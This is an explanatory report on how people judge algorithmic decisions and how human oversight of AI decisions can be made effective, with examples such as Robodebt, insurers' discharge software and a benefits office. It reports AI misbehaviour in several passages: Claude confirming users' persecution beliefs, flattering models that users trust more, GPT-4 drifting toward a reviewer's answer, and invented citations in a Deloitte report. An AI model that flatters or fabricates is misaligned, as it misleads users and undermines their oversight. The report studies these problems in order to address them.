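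In the main test of outrage, with 770 people, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm had discriminated and 73 when the specialist had. Participants also saw less prejudice in the algorithm (59, compared with 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. The researchers had recruited more people after the first 240 showed no clear difference in outrage, which would be a reason for doubt if the result stood alone. But five further experiments found the same pattern for race, age and sex. The gap was smallest in the largest of these, which had 1,503 participants in Britain.

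An average of 61 still means that people were angry. But Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated, and this is harder to justify. An algorithm can't dislike women, so it makes sense not to be angry at its motives. But the company chose the algorithm and could have compared its ratings of men and women before using it. The rejected applicants lose the same jobs whether a person or an algorithm discriminates, and the disparate-impact rule in American law reflects this.

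Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. A company that replaces a prejudiced recruiter with a fairer algorithm may therefore get little public credit.

### One failure, many suspects

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) seems to point the opposite way. It lists "asymmetrical forgiveness" among the reasons people avoid algorithms, meaning that people react more negatively to an algorithm's error than to a person's. The two findings are compatible if people judge discrimination by whether the decision-maker meant harm, but judge a miscalculated benefit by whether they can trust the next calculation. Software looks relatively innocent of malice, but that doesn't make its next calculation more reliable.

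Distrust can also spread to systems that had nothing to do with the error. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) gave 205 people a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose weekly home care fell from 56 hours to 32. In one version an algorithm had cut her hours, and in the other a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. The average was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person.

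The gap was about as large in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. People who did better on a quiz about AI were no less prone to the extra distrust. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to how similar people think algorithms are. When the researchers told readers that the systems had little in common, the extra distrust disappeared.

Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest effect, and nobody in these experiments was applying for benefits. Still, it means that a careful agency in Kentucky can lose some public trust because of a careless one in Arkansas. Longoni and colleagues consider it a mistake to judge one agency's system by another's failure, because American agencies get their systems from many different suppliers or build their own. That inference is more reasonable now that so many products run on models from a few developers.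 If two agencies use the same model for the same task, a failure at one is a good reason to check the other.

### What a reviewer does for a reputation

Having a human reviewer probably helps protect organisations from public criticism for relying on AI before anything goes wrong. In survey experiments on public decisions such as school admissions and policing, people rated decisions as fairest when a person was heavily involved in using the machine's prediction, and least fair when the decisions were fully automated.

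After a mistake, the benefit is less certain. In experiments about a judge releasing a drunk driver who then kills someone, people didn't blame the judge any less if an algorithm had recommended release. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI share responsibility for a task, people shift it towards the person, much as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. But having a reviewer may not spare the organisation blame, since *How Humans Judge Machines* reports that handing work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command. The insurer's doctor and its chief executive could both be blamed more than they expected.

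Some people blame the AI itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases involving generative AI. In one, criminals used an AI-cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. About 36% assigned some of it to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

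Jurors often moved some of the AI's share of the fault to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed it. They did so in 27% to 73% of the cases in which they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Suppose a juror first assigns 30% of the fault to the AI and none to a victim who lost $100,000, then moves ten percentage points from the AI to the victim. In most American states, the victim could then recover at most $90,000. Where the law bars claims by anyone partly at fault, the victim would get nothing.

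That range is too wide, and the sample too small, to predict what real juries would do. But the result is still a reason not to say that "the AI" made a mistake. People who say this have not yet decided which person or company should pay, and when they do, they may choose the person who was harmed.

### Jobs that people would keep from AI

The complaint that a machine should not decide at all is the hardest to separate from the others, because someone who says it may mean that the machine isn't good enough yet. Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley found a way to tell the difference in a 2025 survey, described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. In the survey, 2,357 American adults each rated a sample of jobs from a list of 940 occupations. They first said whether they would support automating each job with the AI available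 at the time, then answered again imagining an AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI available at the time, and 58% with a better and cheaper AI. Much of the opposition was therefore about performance, even if people might have expressed it as a matter of principle.

For a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people thought using AI was inherently wrong, however well it performed. Friis and Riley also identify "moral friction zones", where AI may be able to do the work but people morally object to it. These include fraud examiners, whose work resembles what the Australian government automated. In other jobs, such as cashier, people were ready to accept AI before it could do the work.

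The survey asked about whole occupations, so it doesn't show which decisions within a job people would hand over. Someone who rejects an AI therapist might welcome software that warns a human therapist about a dangerous combination of drugs. The survey also asked people to assume that the AI was better. A hospital or benefits office has to persuade them of that, and after Robodebt an Australian agency would have good reason to expect people not to believe it.

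Evidence that an AI is accurate doesn't answer an objection of principle. A grieving patient may want to talk to someone who has also lost a parent, however well the software performs. A clinic fails her if it conceals that she is talking to an AI, or gives her no other choice. If it tells her the truth and offers her a human therapist, she has much less to complain about, even if other patients choose the AI. Moral objections can also harm people who don't share them. If a town has no therapist, public disgust at AI therapy could leave its residents with no help. Friis and Riley note, in an abstract quoted in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), that societies often resist technologies that would otherwise benefit them.

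### When blame and fault part

An organisation that deploys AI carefully can still face a scandal. A hospital might test an AI system on its own patients, adopt it, and then miss 25 cancers a year instead of 40. One of those 25 could be a tumour that any medical student would have seen, and the patient's family might show the scan to a journalist. Journalists can't interview the 15 or so people who benefit each year, because nobody knows who they are.

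According to research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. If an AI misses an obvious tumour, people will probably conclude that it is bad at finding cancer. If a radiologist made the same mistake, her colleagues might reasonably doubt the rest of her work. But an AI can make it and still do better than radiologists overall, because its errors don't follow what humans find easy or hard.

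The same scan is much better evidence about the checking. If the hospital had promised that a radiologist would read every image, she should have seen a tumour that was obvious to a student. Similarly, the invented citations that cost Deloitte part of its fee were weak evidence about the quality of its other analysis, but strong evidence about whether anyone had looked up the references. One such case doesn't prove that nobody looked, since reviewers who do look, like the Greek teachers, still leave errors in place, but several would be hard to explain any other way.

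People who deploy AI carelessly escape notice when those they harm can't see the error. Job applicants rejected by software, for example, usually can't tell whether it made a mistake. Robodebt, by contrast, sent each person a demand for a specific sum, so anyone who still had payslips could show that it was wrong. Thousands of people also received their demands at about the same time. The patients who sued over nH Predict at least knew what day their care had ended.

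Amazon faced outrage over a recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the names of women's colleges, although the company says it never used the tool. An employer that has never tested its screening software is less likely to face such criticism, because nobody has found a fault to report.

The amount of anger is therefore a poor guide to how badly an organisation has behaved. What people complain about and how the organisation responds are more informative. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister about Robodebt. It explained that averaging people's income produced wrong debts, and that the department was charging penalties without establishing that it had contacted the person. The government could have tested the first claim within weeks by choosing 200 debts at random, getting the payslips from employers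 and counting how many were real. The government had a specific explanation of the error, reports of it from many unrelated people and the means to check, but it kept averaging for almost three more years.

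## What makes human oversight work better?

Checking 200 random debts would have exposed Robodebt's flaw without changing how staff reviewed individual files. Most research on improving oversight, however, focuses on what reviewers see on their screens and in what order. Researchers can test such changes in a short online experiment, which is probably why there is more evidence about screen design than about workloads or managers.

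### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first tends to use it as the starting point for her own. One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until she has recorded hers, which the European Data Protection Supervisor suggests for work that isn't urgent. Her recorded answer also gives the organisation the independent judgement it needs to measure how much she relies on the AI.

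*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors do better if they assess a case before using AI or use it from the start. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases based on real patients, using a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 43 wrote down an assessment before seeing the AI's, and the other 27 could use the AI from the start. The first group scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis, while the second group scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but the second group did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, and that gap probably wasn't due to chance.

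Judging first looks bad here partly because the AI alone scored higher than either group, so a doctor who stuck to her own view often lost points. When the doctors who had judged first revised their answers, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Writing down an answer first can protect a doctor's judgement from the AI's influence, whether that judgement is right or wrong. The trial measured the average quality of the answers, not how many of the AI's mistakes the doctors caught, which is what an insurer would most want to know.

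The doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. Everett and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that the AI then seemed to drift towards those answers, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. An organisation that wants two separate opinions should therefore give the AI the file without the reviewer's view.

The main drawback is that the software saves the insurer's doctor little work if he must estimate every discharge date himself. The insurer could instead hide the recommendation in one in ten files, chosen at random. That would keep the doctor in practice and let the insurer measure how often he and the software disagree, but it wouldn't protect the other patients if he starts with the software's date.

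### Questions that interrupt

Researchers call a design "cognitive forcing" if it makes people stop and think before they accept an answer, for example by hiding the AI's answer or asking the reviewer why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking this question reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. It also reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

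Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also cites evidence that forcing is more helpful to people who do enjoy it, so it may help least with the reviewers who most need it.

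The wording probably matters too. Mitchell and colleagues propose questions for high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. The insurer's doctor can easily click past "Are you sure?", but "What in the last three days of nursing notes argues against this date?" would lead him to the note that the woman with the broken hip can't stand. But if he has to answer that question 40 times a day, he will soon have a stock reply, so the insurer should ask it only for refusals that would be hard to reverse.

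### Warnings

Warning people that an AI can be wrong takes little effort, and the evidence that it helps is better than one might expect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify invented tissue samples by which colour of cell was more common. An AI labelled each sample and was wrong about one type, which made up a sixth of the samples. They told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct, which is the same information. A third group got no figure.

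| What students were told | Errors on the samples the AI got wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% |

The only statistically significant difference was between the top and bottom rows, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. This is weak evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", but a deployer loses nothing by choosing the blunter wording.

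In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general message that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on samples the AI had mislabelled from about 30% to 17%. The message didn't make people noticeably worse on samples the AI had labelled correctly. When people then worked without the AI, those who hadn't seen the message repeated its mistake in about 28% of cases, compared with about 14% for those who had. A warning may therefore also protect reviewers' judgement in later cases.

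The students who got no figure later guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the truth than either of the other groups' guesses. They knew roughly how often it failed but still followed it when it was wrong. The sessions were short, though, and nobody knows whether a doctor who has seen the same warning every morning for a year still pays attention to it.

### Why explanations can backfire

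An AI's explanation often works as an argument for its answer, when it should let a reviewer check the reasoning and reject the answer if the reasoning is bad. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. People who saw the assessments agree still followed the advice more. When the assessments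 disagreed, people who saw them behaved no differently from those who saw only the combined advice.

Written explanations also made people follow the AI more, and their accuracy rose. Following an AI that is right three times in four can raise accuracy even if people get no better at spotting its mistakes, and these people got no better. A deployer that tested explanations only by average accuracy would conclude that they had improved oversight. The result doesn't mean reviewers should always ignore agreement between two sources, which in real systems may be a fair sign that the answer is right. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and stating what the conflict implies about the system's reliability.

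*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. For example, an insurer's doctor can verify "She walked 20 metres on Tuesday (page 12)" in a few seconds, but "Patients like her usually go home on day 17" gives him nothing to check.

But a page reference can be accurate and still mislead him if the nurse's contrary note is on page 40. The software should also link to the strongest evidence against its recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

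### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

If reviewers can't read everything properly, the software could send them only the cases it is unsure about. It gives each answer a confidence score, and any case below a threshold goes to a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets out the costs for content moderation, weighing the price of a review against the price of a mistake that slips through. Its calculation assumes that a person who reviews a wrong answer catches the error. Allowing for reviewers who miss some, and ignoring the errors they add, a case is worth reviewing when

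(1 − p) × c × harm > cost of a review

where p is the probability that the AI is right and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. Take a reviewer who catches half the errors at $15 a review. If a wrong refusal does $8,000 of harm, she should see every refusal in which the AI is less than about 99.6% sure. If a wrong payment costs $400, she need only see payments below 92.5%.

Routing low-confidence cases to a human reviewer makes her overrides more likely to be right, because a larger share of the cases she sees contain mistakes. But routing depends entirely on the model's confidence estimates. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) cites evidence that language models' judgements of their own correctness are informative but imperfectly calibrated, so a model that reports 99% confidence may be right less often than that.

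Suppose the AI gets 300 of 10,000 claims wrong, and a reviewer checks only the 1,000 with the lowest confidence scores, which contain 180 of the errors. A reviewer who catches half of those removes 90. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the other 120, because those claims had higher confidence scores and nobody checked them. If the software has merged the records of two women with the same name, it may find no contradictions in the combined file and report 99% confidence. Robodebt's averaging would have received an equally high score, because its arithmetic was correct.

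Confident errors can also stay hidden for years. As *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) explains, a system that learns from its reviewers gets feedback only on the cases it sends them. The remedy is to send them a random share of the confident cases as well. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the American food-benefit programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, while 25 met it by combining those reviews with ordinary checks of other cases. When the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. These results are simulated, but they suggest that ordinary checks are most valuable when the AI is worse than its buyer believes.

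Simple rules can also catch some errors that an AI system makes with high confidence. The EDPS gives the example of sending a case to a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The rule should apply whatever the confidence score.

When an AI withholds advice on some cases, it also changes how people respond to the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal-finance decisions with an AI that either always advised or sometimes held back. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while the others tended to accept less. The advice was always sound and the AI held back at random, so better advice can't explain the difference. The researchers think that self-described experts tire of repeatedly weighing the AI's opinion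 against their own. Occasional silence may help such experts if they ignore good advice, but it would do harm if it led them to accept bad advice.

### Time, authority and practice

No screen design will help a doctor who has 72 seconds for a review that takes six minutes. A workload limit sets the time for each file, so when too many files arrive, the letters go out late. The delay makes the shortage of review time visible, because the insurer must hire more reviewers, use the AI for fewer decisions or explain why the letters are late.

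Reviewers also need to be able to use their authority to disagree without fearing consequences from their employer, according to the EDPS. It describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending worked with AI recommendations, some from a system built to reduce bias. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had told them to. A written right to override the AI would have changed little for them. The insurer would do better to stop rewarding doctors for short stays, and to make agreeing with the software take as much effort as disagreeing.

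Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI to limit fatigue and the loss of skill. They draw on research into automation and attention, but they haven't tested these measures together on people who oversee AI agents. The measures also have drawbacks. A reviewer who moves to another team every few months stays fresher but may never learn to recognise a rare condition in the files. If she decides one case in ten without AI, those cases take longer, and if the AI is more accurate than she is, some people get worse decisions. The organisation could avoid that harm by using old cases for practice, although she would know that her decisions had no effect.

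A second reviewer is the most familiar safeguard for important decisions. The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision and two reviewers who judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If each catches 30% of the AI's errors and their misses are unrelated, two separate reviews catch 51%. If both miss the same hard cases, the second review adds almost nothing. Two reviewers may also each leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk of blurred responsibility when they applied their oversight framework to a hiring process with two official overseers.

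### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

None of these measures shows whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports test their screeners directly, with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether she spotted them. The EDPS recommends this method for overseers of automated decisions, partly because it keeps people alert when real errors are rare.

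An office can test its reviewers by taking old case files with known answers, inserting a wrong recommendation in some of them and mixing them into the normal queue. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between about 26% and 55%. The office also needs to include old cases with correct recommendations to see how many she wrongly overturns, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

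*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they missed omissions about as often as false statements.

Planting errors tests reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak points out that nobody knows how closely these errors resemble those in real papers. An office that plants obvious errors will get a catch rate that is too high. Any office that plants errors must also make sure that no planted decision reaches a real person.

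Staff may reasonably dislike the tests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. If a missed error costs a reviewer her bonus, she will learn to recognise test files or reject anything doubtful. She has less reason to do either if the missed error leads to a break or more training instead.

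Many organisations report the override rate because their software records it automatically. Like VioGén's 95% acceptance rate, it doesn't show whether reviewers changed the right cases. If the rate falls, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Setting a target makes the rate a worse measure, because reviewers can meet the target by overturning good decisions. The rate becomes useful alongside other measures. If overrides fall while reviews get shorter and reviewers miss more planted errors, fatigue is a much better explanation than an improvement in the AI.

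### Checks beyond the reviewer

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs. In the systemic layer, people look at results across many cases and can retrain the AI or redesign the work. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. The insurer's doctor works only in the real-time layer. If he notices that the software is always too early with hip fractures, he can correct the files he sees, but he needs to be able to report the problem to someone who can change the software.

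Before deployment, an organisation can test whether its reviewers can do the job, which is what Ben Green wants governments to prove. *READY or Not* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents, treating human review as part of the system under evaluation. The insurer could take 400 closed cases in which experts agree on the right discharge date and compare the software alone, its doctors alone and the two together, giving the doctors the same six minutes per file that they will have at work. It should decide beforehand what result would make it abandon the plan, because by the time the results arrive it will have paid for the software and will want to use it.

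Such a test can go out of date when the software or the patients change, so the organisation also needs to audit outcomes. The EDPS recommends samples that include different groups of people, with more checks on risky or low-confidence cases. Sampling still misses some harm and finds some too late. The EDPS also wants external auditors, and cites a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that they serve limited terms so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they inspect. Laux also proposes that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight.

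Appeals can bring in facts missing from the file. They work much better if a successful appeal makes someone look for similar cases. Australia's tribunal corrected one false debt at a time while the department kept producing more. However, a good appeals process also attracts hopeless appeals, which someone has to read.

There is still no agreed standard for assessing how well human oversight works. The EDPS calls for common measures, and Gaube and colleagues list how to evaluate oversight among the unsolved problems.

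### What the AI tells its user

How an AI presents its answers can make a reviewer's work easier or harder. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants its model to behave, accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but that changes if she has said she wants to learn. The constitution also says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, encourage independent thinking and avoid flattery.

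The 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec states that a model should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. It ranks possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The test of what a user would endorse works less well when someone else bears the consequences. The insurer's doctor might, on reflection, be glad that Claude saves him from reading 40 pages of notes, while the patient would want him to read them. Under the constitution, Claude should also weigh harm to other people, but it may not know that its summary will determine whether someone's care ends.

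Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and real conversations can fall short. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of "disempowerment", meaning exchanges that risked distorting the user's view of reality or leading them to judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote personal messages that the user seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher for personal subjects such as relationships, and even a low rate can affect many people when a product has millions of users. The researchers judged the risk from the conversations and couldn't follow what happened to people afterwards.

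Users rated the riskier conversations higher. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with research on flattering models. These models endorsed users' behaviour more often than people judging the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted them more than less flattering models. A deployer that chooses its AI by asking staff which one they like may therefore end up with the one that makes them least critical. It may also drop an effective forcing design because staff complain about it.

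Having an AI flag more doubts is only a partial solution, since an AI that flags everything is of little use. Suppose it writes 1,000 case summaries and 30 contain a serious mistake. Adding "this summary may contain errors" to all 1,000 doesn't help the reviewer decide which ones to check. If the AI instead marks 60 summaries with a specific doubt, such as two different dates of birth, and 20 of the 30 mistakes are among them, a third of the summaries she checks will contain a mistake. But the other ten mistakes are in the 940 unmarked summaries, which she may now read less carefully.

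One compromise is to give users fewer cautions on subjects they know well. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, gave language models a profile of a user who specialized in computing. The models added cautions to one of 30 questions about computing and to all 30 about medicine and law. The study used exam questions and didn't test whether the cautions changed anyone's decisions. An insurer should also hesitate before using this approach with its doctors, because they would get the fewest cautions about medicine, where their job is to find mistakes.

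### A benefits office that combines the measures

Imagine a benefits office that handles 10,000 claims a month. Its AI recommends paying 7,000 and refusing 3,000. The office pays the 7,000 automatically and audits a sample afterwards, but a caseworker reviews every refusal before the letter goes out. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take 1,000 hours a month, or about six hours a day for eight caseworkers. If refusals rise, the office must hire more caseworkers or delay letters to keep each review at 20 minutes.

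Before the office started using the AI, it tested its caseworkers on old claims. When a claimant's statement conflicts with an employer's record, a fixed rule hides the AI's recommendation until the caseworker has made her own decision. On other refusals, she sees the recommendation with links to the evidence on both sides. Caseworkers have no target for agreeing with the AI. Each month, the office plants test files in the queue, and an expert decides 150 randomly chosen refusals from scratch.

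Suppose 240 of the 3,000 recommended refusals are wrong. In 100 cases, the AI relied on the wrong one of two conflicting records. In 80, a document that would have proved the claim never reached the file. In the other 60, the claimant is paid weekly, and the software treated a month with five paydays as a pay rise.

| Cause | Wrong refusals | Caseworkers catch | Appeals correct | Search after the audit finds | Still wrong |
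|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting records | 100 | 70 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Missing document | 80 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Fifth payday | 60 | 5 | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 85 | 45 | 45 | 65 |

Caseworkers do best on conflicting records, because the rule tells them where to look and they decide before seeing the AI's answer. They catch few of the payday errors, because the AI is confident about those, its explanation cites real payslips, and the total is correct. The planted files don't help either, because nobody knew about the fault to plant it. The expert's sample of 150 would contain about three such cases on average. Together with ten successful appeals from people with weekly pay, these are enough to make someone search for the rest. Those 45 people get their money perhaps two months late, and some may have missed their rent by then.

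The caseworkers also add mistakes. If they overturn 1% of the 2,760 correct refusals, the office will pay about 28 people who don't qualify. Some of the 7,000 automatic payments will be wrong, and the sample will miss most of these errors unless they share a cause.

That leaves 65 people with a wrong refusal, 40 of them because a document never arrived. A better explanation won't help a caseworker who doesn't have the document, and an expert working from the same file will probably refuse the claim too. The office could phone every claimant before refusing a claim and ask whether anything is missing. At ten minutes a call, that would take 500 hours a month, or four more caseworkers.
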